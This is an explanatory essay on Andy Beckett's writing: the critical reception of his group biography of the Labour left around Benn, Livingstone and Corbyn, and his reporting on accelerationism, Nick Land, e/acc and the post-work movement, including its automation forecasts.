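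By 1986 the council was funding more than 2,000 organisations, with grants worth over £50 million a year, according to Phipps in *How the left made a difference*. The recipients included gay, black and women's groups, but also playgroups, pensioners, law centres and religious bodies. The grants made the council notorious, yet they came to only about 2 per cent of its final budget. The council also set up one of the country's first equal opportunities units and displayed the unemployment figures on the outside of County Hall, where Conservative MPs could see them from across the river.

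Some of the most useful testimony comes from an opponent, Rutherford (2024), who describes in *How the Corbynite left hit self-destruct* moving to Corbyn's constituency in 1983, when the area was in decline. The GLC rebuilt the semi-derelict houses in his street, families moved in and the neighbourhood became more orderly.

A dispute over the GLC's budget also split the group. In 1985 the Thatcher government limited what councils could raise in rates. McDonnell wanted the GLC to join other Labour councils in refusing to set a budget at all. Livingstone thought the GLC could keep to the limit without major cuts, and decided to stay within the law. McDonnell said publicly that Livingstone had betrayed the campaign to save his career. At the end of a 23-hour meeting, Labour right-wingers helped pass a Conservative budget even lower than the one Livingstone had proposed.

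Beckett argues that the GLC's influence outlived its abolition in 1986, and that its emphasis on diversity, which once seemed extreme, now appears in "standard memos from human resources". In his view, the GLC also changed Londoners' idea of their city, from a declining imperial capital to a cosmopolitan one.

It is hard to say how much of this the GLC caused. Binette found Beckett's case convincing but conceded that nobody can quantify the group's contribution. Attitudes to race and homosexuality became more liberal in many western countries, including those with nothing like the GLC, so the change in Britain may well have happened without it. But the council acted early, which probably made it easier for other public bodies to follow.

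The argument is stronger for London's government. When Labour rigged its selection to stop Livingstone becoming its candidate for mayor in 2000, he stood as an independent and won. He brought in free bus travel for under-18s in full-time education and a congestion charge on drivers, an idea that came partly from Milton Friedman, the economist Thatcher's circle had admired. By then he had given up much of his old economic programme and was working with business.

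The group's record on the economy as a whole is much weaker. Labour's manifesto of February 1974 promised an irreversible shift of wealth and power towards working people, but Britain is now less equal than it was then. Sutcliffe-Braithwaite points out that some policies in the heavily Bennite manifesto of 1983 later became common sense, including a minimum wage and a ban on foxhunting. Britain also left the European Union in 2020, as Benn had wanted, though under a Conservative government.

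### Siege or self-destruction

The sharpest disagreement about the book is over why Corbyn failed. He won the Labour leadership in 2015 with 59.5 per cent of the vote, took 40 per cent in the 2017 general election and lost badly in 2019. Beckett puts great weight on the hostility Corbyn faced. "It is hard to be a radical under siege," he writes. Some Labour officials worked slowly to frustrate the leadership, and Corbyn's own MPs passed a vote of no confidence in him by 172 to 40.

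Steer notes that all five politicians received death threats, and that a man who drove a van into a crowd near Finsbury Park Mosque in 2017 had meant to attack Corbyn. Airey Neave, a Conservative MP close to Thatcher, reportedly plotted a coup in the 1970s against a possible Benn government. Beckett had written about talk of a British coup in his first book. The overthrow of Salvador Allende comes up again in The Searchers because the five often mentioned it and sometimes joked about it. Corbyn told Beckett that in 2001 an excited Benn, then 75, told him and McDonnell in a Commons dining room that he had just had a death threat and said, "I'm still relevant!"

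Rutherford thinks the Corbynites mostly caused their own downfall. In his account, Corbyn wanted to please everyone and avoided difficult decisions, so the party had no real leader, and his supporters filled the gap with intolerance and attacks on supposed enemies. Rutherford is not neutral, since he had a role in Labour Together, which wanted to win Labour's internal arguments, and he says he was probably one of the "many enemies" in the book's subtitle. But he calls the book absorbing, and remembers Corbyn coming round one Saturday to help his son with a school project.

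Beckett's own material partly supports Rutherford. Phipps says that Beckett contrasts Corbyn's increasingly conventional and centralised leadership with Livingstone's flexibility when the GLC was under similar attack. If Livingstone could adapt and Corbyn could not, the attacks cannot be the whole explanation. However, Brexit made it harder for Corbyn to adapt, because two-thirds of Labour's voters had backed Remain while its Leave voters were concentrated in seats the party needed to keep.

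Antisemitism is the most serious charge. In 2020 the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality watchdog, found "serious failings" in how Labour handled it under Corbyn. He replied that opponents had dramatically overstated the scale of the problem for political reasons, and Labour suspended him. Rutherford thinks Beckett tries so hard to distance Corbyn from antisemitism that he more or less denies it existed. Steer found the same pages tactful and objective.

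The lines that other reviewers quote do not support Rutherford's wording, but they show what troubled him. Beckett writes that Corbyn was "horrified, and sometimes paralysed" by the questioning of his anti-racism, and that his enemies "had finally found an attack line that worked". In these lines Beckett does not deny that the party had a problem, but he treats it mainly as something that happened to Corbyn, when it had also happened to Labour's Jewish members.

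The barrister Martin Forde, who reported on Labour's factions in 2022, found that some people on both sides had used antisemitism as a weapon. Conrad Teixeira, a reader of the London Review of Books, cited Forde in a letter of December 2024 as evidence that Corbyn had been right about exaggeration. Forde's finding does not show this, because people can use a complaint for factional ends whether or not it is true.

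### London, Labour and the single thread

The book's harshest review was Hassan's *How Not to do Radicalism*, in which he called it "one long apology for the Labour left" and doubted that its five subjects belong together. He counted at least five separate stories in it, including Benn's radicalism, Livingstone's career in London and the rise of Corbyn. His doubt has some basis. Benn was a generation older than the others, Livingstone competed with Abbott for a parliamentary seat and quarrelled with McDonnell, and Corbyn suspended Livingstone from the party in 2016 for saying that Hitler had supported Zionism.

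But a group biography needs people who influenced one another, and these five did. Benn mentored the other four. Steer adds that all five took their politics from the late 1960s yet joined Labour because they wanted the power to change things, when many radicals of their age preferred small parties further left.

Hassan's more damaging objection is that Beckett lets London stand for Britain without defending the choice, and gives only passing mention to the Scottish independence referendum of 2014. Four of the book's five subjects held London seats, and the fifth, Benn, never settled in Bristol in his 33 years as an MP there. Much of the evidence for the group's influence comes from the GLC, so Beckett supports his thesis much better for London than for Britain as a whole.

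He also thinks Beckett is unfair to the Labour right, whose members appear mainly as plotters while the left makes honest mistakes. But Beckett has good evidence for the early 1980s. John Golding, a right-wing Labour MP, admitted to letting some of the "barmiest" Bennite policies into the 1983 manifesto so that the left would take the blame for defeat. When Benn lost his seat, Golding said, "We counted it as a Labour gain." The left never carried out the purge that journalists expected. A rule let local parties drop their MPs, but they dropped only a handful in the 1980s, some of them left-wingers such as Ernie Roberts, whom Abbott replaced in Hackney.

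Sutcliffe-Braithwaite thought Beckett judged these disputes fairly. She rejected the right's usual charge that the left does not care about winning, pointing out that Corbyn's 2017 manifesto promised to renew the Trident nuclear missiles and recruit more police. She was also more willing than Steer or Phipps to credit the right with ideas and a purpose beyond office.

Steer, writing for the left-wing publisher Verso, valued the book as a correction. Political writers had mostly ignored Corbyn, Abbott and McDonnell for thirty years, or dismissed them as purists and bullies, and he thought Beckett had shown them to be serious and imaginative. But he noted that Beckett, who prefers to show the Labour left as modernisers, says little about how they increasingly presented themselves in the 1990s and 2000s as guardians of the party's traditional values against New Labour.

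Evidence could in principle settle Steer's point and the one about London, but not Hassan and Rutherford's main objection, which is that the left's leaders should have compromised more. Beckett ended the book with a talk Bernie Sanders gave in London in 2023. The audience reminded him of Corbyn's mass meetings, and he did not think the Britain he saw there had had its time. Rutherford replied that the politicians in the book had had theirs.

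### Benn, Ali and Brown

Beckett has returned to several of these subjects in the London Review of Books. His February 2025 essay on Tariq Ali, a leader of the London protests of 1968, begins with Ali's arrest at Munich airport less than three weeks after the 11 September 2001 attacks. The police were suspicious of a book by Marx and a copy of the Times Literary Supplement that Ali had annotated.

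"Almost Alone", his essay on Benn's beliefs, followed in September 2025. It opens with Benn's 1998 Commons speech against bombing Iraq. Beckett observes that people share a clip of it on social media whenever Britain is about to bomb another country. The sharing shows the kind of influence he claimed for Benn in *The Searchers*, but also its limits, since governments keep going to war.

A reader, Shaun Spiers, accused Benn of splitting the Labour Party. Beckett replied that this was "a bit unfair", because the Labour right had split it in 1981 by leaving to form the Social Democratic Party. He is correct about who left. Twenty-eight Labour MPs joined the new party, and Benn began his campaign for the deputy leadership only after its launch. But Beckett's reply does not address why the founders left. They were responding to new rules, which Benn's allies had fought for, that ended MPs' exclusive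 right to choose the leader.

Beckett's later essay on Gordon Brown starts in August 2007, when two-thirds of voters approved of the new prime minister and Labour was well ahead in the polls. Jacobin's reviewer had noticed Beckett's interest in the what-if moments of British politics, and Brown's first summer in office was one of them.

Beckett suggested at the end of *The Searchers* that Keir Starmer's Labour might be borrowing economic ideas from McDonnell's time as shadow chancellor. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, wants to reduce the Treasury's control over government and move power to the regions, according to Prospect. He had a new office, Number 10 North, ready in Manchester within three days. Benn and Livingstone also wanted to take power away from Whitehall, but so have many politicians who weren't influenced by either of them.

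## Reporting on accelerationism and a world without jobs

On 11 May 2017 the Guardian published Beckett's Long Read on accelerationism, which until then had mostly interested philosophers, artists and bloggers. Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast*, a history of the movement by a sympathetic blogger, gives that date as when the word reached the general public. Eight months later Beckett published a second Long Read, on post-work, the view that paid work should lose its central place in life. Both articles deal with radicals who welcomed automation, and the political theorist Nick Srnicek helped shape both sets of ideas.

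### Noys, Land and the manifesto

The critic Benjamin Noys gave the word "accelerationism" its present meaning in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), though it had appeared earlier in Roger Zelazny's science fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967). Noys used it for a tendency in French philosophy after the failed revolt of May 1968. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or push its disruptive effects further, and leaned towards the second. Noys thought this was a mistake, but some on the left adopted his label. *A Marxist heresy?*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, described the "accelerationist turn" as yet another of the recent turns in theory.

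Beckett's article also covered the movement's earlier British history at the University of Warwick. The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) formed there in October 1995 around Sadie Plant and Nick Land. It mixed French philosophy with cyberpunk novels and jungle, a fast style of dance music. The group told the music journalist Simon Reynolds by email that it was the name of a door in the philosophy department and was using the university as "a temporary habitat" (ReynoldsRetro blog, 2014). It added that the official position was that the CCRU did not exist and never had.

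Land was the group's most influential thinker. Maya B. Kronic, who was an undergraduate at Warwick in 1992 and was then known as Robin Mackay, remembered him as a teacher who made philosophy seem urgent. In his essay "Meltdown" (1994), Land described a planet taken over by a "technocapital singularity", a runaway process in which markets and machines improve each other until people no longer matter. He wrote of capital that "Man is something for it to overcome: a problem, drag." He also thought artificial intelligence might overtake biological intelligence within a few decades, which now looks like one of his better predictions.

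Land did not regard this as a warning. He later told readers to do nothing and let the process run. He also joined the neoreactionary movement, which rejects equality and democracy. Xenogothic calls him a proponent of scientific racism. Iain Hamilton Grant, another philosopher from the Warwick group, told Beckett that he tried not to read Land's recent work and that it embarrassed people in the accelerationist movement.

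Srnicek and Alex Williams wanted to separate accelerationism's interest in technology from Land's politics. In their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), published on the website Critical Legal Thinking, they accused him of confusing speed with acceleration. Capitalism moves fast, they argued, but always within the same limits, and it mostly produces slightly better gadgets. Real acceleration, for them, would mean choosing a direction. They wanted to keep capitalism's factories, logistics networks and computer platforms because a different society could put them to common use.

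Srnicek and Williams were nearly as critical of the left. They called its attachment to local projects, direct action and endless meetings "folk politics", and thought it useless against a global system. They wanted the left to learn economic modelling and network analysis, and to plan. One of their examples was Cybersyn, the Chilean computer network that Beckett had written about ten years earlier. They insisted they were not techno-utopians, since technology would never be enough without political action.

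The manifesto was vague about who would take that action. It called for popular control of the media, a rebuilt working-class movement, and an intellectual network like the Mont Pelerin Society, which had spread free-market ideas. The critic Mark Fisher, a former member of the CCRU who sympathised with the manifesto, had seen this difficulty when accelerationism first emerged. He warned that accelerationism would be a parlour game without some group able and willing to push capitalism into becoming something else.

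For a few years the Labour left looked like such a group. Srnicek and Williams developed the manifesto's ideas in *Inventing the Future* (2015). Viewpoint Magazine's *The Future Has Already Happened* suggests that John McDonnell, then shadow chancellor, had read the book, because he promised "socialism with an iPad" a few days later. In 2019 Labour offered every home free broadband from a publicly owned company. Neither example proves that accelerationists influenced policy, and socialists have long wanted to nationalise utilities.

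### How accelerationists answered Beckett

The first response was friendly, or at least neutral. Urbanomic, which published the main anthology of accelerationist writing, posted a link to Beckett's article on its website the same day, without comment, under the heading *A Brief History of Time-Travel* (2017).

Xenogothic's *the hellthreads* (2018) was ruder. The blogger was reading Beckett's *When the Lights Went Out* at the time and thought it a great book, but added that "perhaps it's best he sticks to the past than butcher the future". The blogger objected to Beckett's definition of accelerationists by a set of shared beliefs, including a liking for automation, deregulation and small government. The blogger conceded that this was "not wrong" but had never met an active accelerationist who would agree with all of it.

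The manifesto supports this, since it calls for economic planning and collective control of technology, not a smaller state and freer markets. Beckett had written that accelerationists often favour deregulation, not that they all do, but a newcomer could easily have missed the distinction. Kronic, who co-edited the Urbanomic anthology, had stressed in CCCB Lab's *The Accelerationist Vertigo (II)* that there were many accelerationisms, and gave this as the main reason for publishing the book.

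Xenogothic was more forgiving in *Nowhere Fast*, conceding that nobody could explain every faction in a mainstream newspaper and that accelerationists were still working out their own position. But the essay also makes a more serious objection, drawn from Fisher. In 2013 he had complained that people took accelerationism to mean cheering on every capitalist process, particularly the worst, in the hope of a final crisis. Fisher thought capitalism creates desires and abilities that it cannot satisfy or contain, and that only these should be accelerated. Xenogothic thought Beckett had missed this, so his readers would finish the article unsure what accelerationists were fighting for.

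The article may have had some effect in Parliament. The Labour MP Jon Cruddas attacked accelerationism in the New Statesman as a threat to ethical socialism and liberal democracy (Cruddas (2018), in *The humanist left must challenge the rise of cyborg socialism*). Xenogothic suspected that Cruddas took his definition from the popular version that Beckett had helped to spread. This is a guess, but the timing fits, and few other accounts reached as many readers.

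### The movement since 2017

The meaning of "accelerationism" soon changed. On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. His manifesto used the word once in 87 pages, to mean provoking conflict until society broke down. Journalists quickly took up the term, and a widely read Vox article that November described it as an idea inspiring white supremacist killers. The blogger Xenogothic thinks even Land has little in common with the gunman, who wanted to preserve a white race, whereas Land expects technology to dissolve every existing human identity. Xenogothic still blames Land for not openly condemning the attack.

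In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) found very few remaining accelerationists on the left. He saw the word used mainly by the violent far right and in the technology business, where supporters of "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, want to develop AI without regulation so that consciousness, human or otherwise, can spread through the universe. They borrow some of their ideas from Land. Noys concluded that the right-wing version had proved stronger and more persistent.

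His explanation is that accelerationists never thought critically enough about technology. They were right to question the left's fear of it, but they mostly replaced that fear with enthusiasm and a kind of myth, and neglected the important question of who controlled the machines. This criticism fits Land and e/acc well. It is less fair to Srnicek and Williams, who did ask that question but had no convincing plan for changing who was in control. The right had an easier task, since companies were already building the machines and e/acc asked only that governments stay out of the way.

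In its headline, the Guardian had credited a fringe philosophy with predicting the future. Some of the predictions were good. In 2013, Srnicek and Williams expected automation to spread through intellectual work, and it has. But none of the accelerationists of the 1990s or early 2010s had much success predicting who would benefit politically.

### The case against work

Srnicek and Williams dropped the word "accelerationism" in *Inventing the Future* and called for automation, shorter working hours and a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. In January 2018, Beckett published a Long Read about what he described as a loose transatlantic network of post-work thinkers, which by then included Srnicek. The Green European Journal later ran an edited version.

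He began with the failures of work. Almost two-thirds of British people in poverty, around 8 million, lived in households where someone worked. Half of recent graduates had jobs that did not require a degree. The average American wage had stagnated for half a century. Many people had too much work or too little, sometimes both in the same month. Srnicek and Helen Hester argued that exhausted workers had no time for children or elderly parents.

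These figures show that a job is often not enough, but not that people would be better off without one. The most obvious remedies for low pay are higher wages and benefits.

Beckett also discussed the anthropologist David Graeber's claim that a great many jobs are pointless. He admitted that the claim had seemed subjective and crude, but thought that economic data increasingly supported it, because productivity growth was slowing across the rich world. This is weak evidence, because productivity growth can slow for many reasons, including low investment. The slowdown is also hard to reconcile with the article's warning that machines would soon take over much of the economy, since rapid automation should make output per worker rise faster.

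The historical argument is better. Benjamin Hunnicutt, an American historian of work, told Beckett that "work as we know it is a recent construct". In his account, 16th-century Protestants came to see hard work as the way to a good afterlife, 19th-century industrialists needed disciplined workers, and 20th-century consumers wanted goods and self-fulfilment. Earlier societies treated work as a means to an end. The ancient Greeks left much of it to slaves, and some people's leisure has often depended on the labour of others.

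Between 1800 and the 1970s, the average working week in the West fell from about 80 hours to about 40, thanks to trade unions, technology, legislation and some enlightened employers. In 1884 William Morris wanted a four-hour day in beautiful factories with gardens. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour week by the early 21st century. Beckett's British example of shorter hours was the three-day week of 1974. A survey of companies found that productivity rose by about 5 per cent, and people in business and government began to think about a permanent four-day week.

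Beckett argued that Thatcher and Ronald Reagan ended this trend in the 1980s by strengthening employers, cutting welfare and moralising about the unemployed. Graeber told him that conservatives had been afraid of everyone becoming hippies. But this did not happen everywhere. France introduced a 35-hour week in 2000, and the German union IG Metall had just won its members the right to choose a 28-hour week. These examples support Beckett's view that the long-hours culture of Britain and the United States was a political choice.

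### Pagers and power

Employers and politicians often reply that people would not know what to do with more free time. Beckett described a 1989 experiment that seemed to support them. Judith LeFevre and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, psychologists at the University of Chicago, gave pagers to 78 employees of local companies. For a week the pagers went off at frequent but random intervals, and each time the employees filled in a questionnaire about what they were doing and how they felt. Asking them at the time was sensible, since people often misremember their moods.

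The employees recorded far more good feelings at work than in their free time. Their jobs often produced what the psychologists called "flow", absorption in a task that fully used their abilities. At home they mostly watched television, tried to sleep or did very little. The psychologists concluded that American workers were bad at organising unstructured time.

Post-work thinkers reply that this only shows how much damage the work culture has done. In their view, people's ability to enjoy free time weakens if they use it only in short bursts. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot test it, because everyone in the study had a job and the free time it measured was the evenings and weekends of people who had been working all week. To find out whether the ability recovers, researchers would need to follow people whose hours had been reduced for months or years without a cut in pay.

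Beckett thought Frederick Harry Pitts, a lecturer at Bristol University, was possibly the movement's sharpest British critic. Pitts was young, left-wing and a former believer, and he knew about bad jobs from working in call centres. But he noticed that the creative, high-minded life post-work writers described looked a lot like the one they already led. In a paper with Ana Dinerstein of Bath University, he wrote that journalists and academics liked the idea because it would require "little adaptation" from them.

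Pitts also thought post-work was a way to avoid questions about power. He told Beckett that some socialists were tired of trying to improve work and naively hoped to end exploitation by getting rid of work.

The point about journalists is awkward for Beckett because he is a journalist, and he did not answer it. His history offers a partial answer, because the people who won shorter hours were mostly trade unionists in ordinary jobs. But it also makes the point about power harder to dismiss, because the working week shrank while unions were strong, and by 2013 even Srnicek and Williams considered organised labour relatively impotent. If automation arrives while workers are weak, its owners could keep most of the gains.

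David Frayne, a Welsh academic in the post-work network, had already seen something like this. He sometimes collected data for the Welsh government in former mining towns, where worklessness was common but, he said, there were "no social policies to dignify it". Beckett accepted that a kinder version would be harder to create than in the 1970s, because few people on low wages can afford to work less for less pay.

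### The forecast of 2018

Beckett mentioned recent estimates that AI could take over between a third and a half of all jobs within two decades. Such figures were common. In August, Cruddas (2018) gave a range of 22 to 40 per cent for Britain over the same period. The best-known estimate came from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, who published "The Future of Employment" in September 2013. Mueller (2019), in *The Palace of the Future Is Nearly Complete*, writes that it caused panic among policymakers and unions and that it predicted the loss of 47 per cent of jobs by 2030. In fact, Frey and Osborne wrote that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. The paper estimated what machines could do, not how many people would be out of work.

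Beckett's two decades run until about 2038, so it is too early to say whether the estimates were right. The years so far, nearly half of that period, are a poor guide to the rest, because AI can now do far more than it could in 2018 and companies take time to reorganise around it.

Labour politicians and writers were still arguing about post-work after Corbyn's leadership ended. Cruddas defended the value of work in his book *The Dignity of Labour*. The journalist Paul Mason replied that Cruddas and his allies were wrong to denounce a workless future, which Mason considered a route to human liberation (Mason (2021), in *Labour must embrace a post-work future or condemn itself to irrelevance*).

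### What Beckett endorsed

Beckett kept more distance from accelerationism than from post-work ideas. He took accelerationists seriously as forecasters, but Xenogothic complained that he made them look confused, which suggests he was not trying to win them support.

He was much closer to the post-work thinkers. He criticised modern work in his own voice and thought one of the movement's best arguments was that the work ethic is neither natural nor very old. He was more careful about the remedies and job forecasts, which he attributed to others. At the end he recalled a speech Thatcher made two days before her 1979 victory, in which she said that the heresies of one period become the orthodoxies of the next. The end of work, he concluded, "will seem unthinkable – until it has happened". Most heresies, unlike Thatcher's, never become orthodoxies.

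In 2019 Beckett reviewed a more confident book on the same theme for the Guardian, Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*. The book treats the economic and environmental crises as an opportunity for radical change. Beckett praised its "pace, economy and infectious enthusiasm" and thought it had more ideas than a whole shelf of ordinary political books. The publisher chose those lines for publicity, and they praise the writing and the number of ideas, so they do not show that Beckett thought Bastani was right. Beckett does not appear to have taken a public position on AI risk or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.
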